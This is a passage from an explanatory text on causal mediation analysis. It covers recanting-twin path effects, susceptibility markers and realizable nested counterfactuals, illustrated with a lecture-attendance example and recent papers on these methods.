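If there is a recanting witness, researchers can study only the paths that avoid it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) argues that researchers studying the effect through one particular variable are usually not interested in the paths through the witness. For those who are, Díaz proposed *recanting twins* in 2023. A twin is an independent random draw from the distribution of the witness. One equation uses a person's own value and the other uses the twin, so no person has to have two values of the witness. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends the method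 to treatments that change by a rule, such as a shift in each patient's dose.

With two intermediate variables, the method divides the total effect into four path effects and a fifth term, which is zero if there is no recanting witness. Each path effect is zero if the path makes no difference to anyone, whatever values the other paths carry. The twin effects therefore satisfy a version of Miles's criterion for each path. A twin effect has the same sign as the natural path-specific effect if the path affects everyone in the same direction.

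If it doesn't, the signs can differ. In the lecture example with notes, attendance affects the score both directly and through notes, which makes it a recanting witness for the effect through notes. Suppose notes are worth 20 points to a student who was at the lecture and nothing to anyone else, and attending without notes is worth 10 points. All scores under the lecturer's two decisions then stay as they were.

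Suppose 10% of students always attend, 70% attend only if the lectures are not online and 20% attend only if they are. The lectures are online, and we give all students the notes they would have had without online lectures. The 70% now have notes but are absent, so they gain nothing. The 20% attend but have no notes, so they lose 20 points each. The natural effect is therefore −4 points.

To calculate the twin effect, we replace each student's attendance in the score equation with a random draw, so that 30% count as present whether or not they have notes. The share of students with notes rises from 30% to 80%, which raises the average score by 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3 points. The original mix of students has the same attendance rates, so its twin effect is also +3, but its natural effect is zero.

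Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, study how often such disagreements occur. The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome is linear and the witness does not interact with the other intermediate variable. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues derive upper limits on the difference between the two effects. Researchers can calculate these limits from data, assuming independent background factors.

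A further simulation covered 320 settings in four scenarios, with nonlinear effects that could differ in direction between people. Depending on the scenario, the twin and natural effects disagreed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The settings were deliberately difficult, so the rates may be lower in typical studies. But disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's responses to the two decisions, and researchers cannot observe that correlation.

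### Identifying who would have responded

*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* keeps the definition of U_{1,X_0} and describes conditions under which ordinary interventions on groups of people would measure it. It introduces a *susceptibility marker* S, a pre-existing characteristic that the decision does not affect. For an intermediate variable X with values 0 and 1, the conditions are that people with S = 0 have X = 0 under both decisions and people with S = 1 have X = 1 under the old decision. These conditions make S equal to X_0.

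In the original lecture example, S = 0 for students who never attend and S = 1 for the others. If the lecturer can tell them apart, perhaps because the never-attenders all live in another city, an experiment is straightforward. With the lectures online, the lecturer makes the students with S = 1 attend and keeps the others at home. The average is

E[U_{1,1} | S = 1] × 0.8 + E[U_{1,0} | S = 0] × 0.2 = 80 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.2 = 76.

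Unlike the lottery, this experiment also gives 76 in the variant where the never-attenders would score 100.

The conditions imply that the new decision never raises X from 0 to 1, so they fail if some students attend only when the lectures are online. In the paper's vaccine example, the decision is vaccination, X is infection and the outcome is inflammation of the heart. The marker would have to indicate exactly who would become infected without the vaccine. If researchers cannot observe the marker, they need further assumptions, which lead back to the mediation formula. The paper does not claim that its assumptions are plausible in most settings, so the method is most useful when researchers know of a real characteristic that predicts X_0 almost perfectly.

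### Giving different equations different values of the decision

In both the secret recording and the altered CVs, one part of the system responds to one value of a variable while another part responds to a different value, for the same student or applicant. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* calls a counterfactual *realizable* if an experimenter with specified abilities of this kind can sample it. The paper draws on a criterion that Raghavan and Bareinboim published in 2025.

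Suppose the experimenter can choose separately which value of D each equation receives. To apply the criterion, we list every response needed to evaluate the expression, from the inside outward. The experimenter can sample the expression if the list does not contain two different responses of the same variable.

In the lecture example, U_{1,X_0} is realizable because we need only one response of attendance and one of the score. It isn't realizable in the flipping model, because there we need both W_0 and W_1. We also can't sample a student's scores under both decisions together.

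The same paper applies the criterion to agents that learn by trial and error, repeatedly choosing an action and observing its reward. The agent knows the causal graph but not the equations, and its actions can include realizable nested regimes such as a secret recording. Before learning starts, an algorithm uses the graph to remove actions that are equivalent to others or never better than them, while keeping at least one optimal action.

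In the lecture example, a nested regime has no advantage if the lecturer can set attendance directly and the background factors are independent. The average of U_{1,X_0} is then a weighted average of the scores with everyone present and with everyone absent, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. The lecturer can ignore the secret recording and make everyone attend, for an average of 80.

But suppose that the students who never attend have jobs and would score only 40 if they had to come to the lectures, with or without recordings. Making everyone attend with the lectures online would then give 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72, while the secret recording would still give 76. No ordinary intervention on the whole class does as well, because a fixed rule cannot take account of who has a job, whereas the secret recording lets students decide for themselves whether to attend.

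If a quantity is not realizable, experiments can still narrow its bounds. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, show how to choose these experiments before seeing any results. In one of their examples, the quantity is the share of people for whom a treatment makes the difference between a good and a bad outcome, and the observational data leave a range 60 percentage points wide. An experiment that gives everyone the treatment, or one that withholds it from everyone, is certain to reduce the range to at most 50 points. Doing both reduces it to at most 40.

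Finding the best set of experiments within a budget is computationally hard in general. But when the researcher could choose only one experiment, simple checks of the graph ruled out 50% to 88% of the candidates on average in tests on random graphs and standard benchmark networks.
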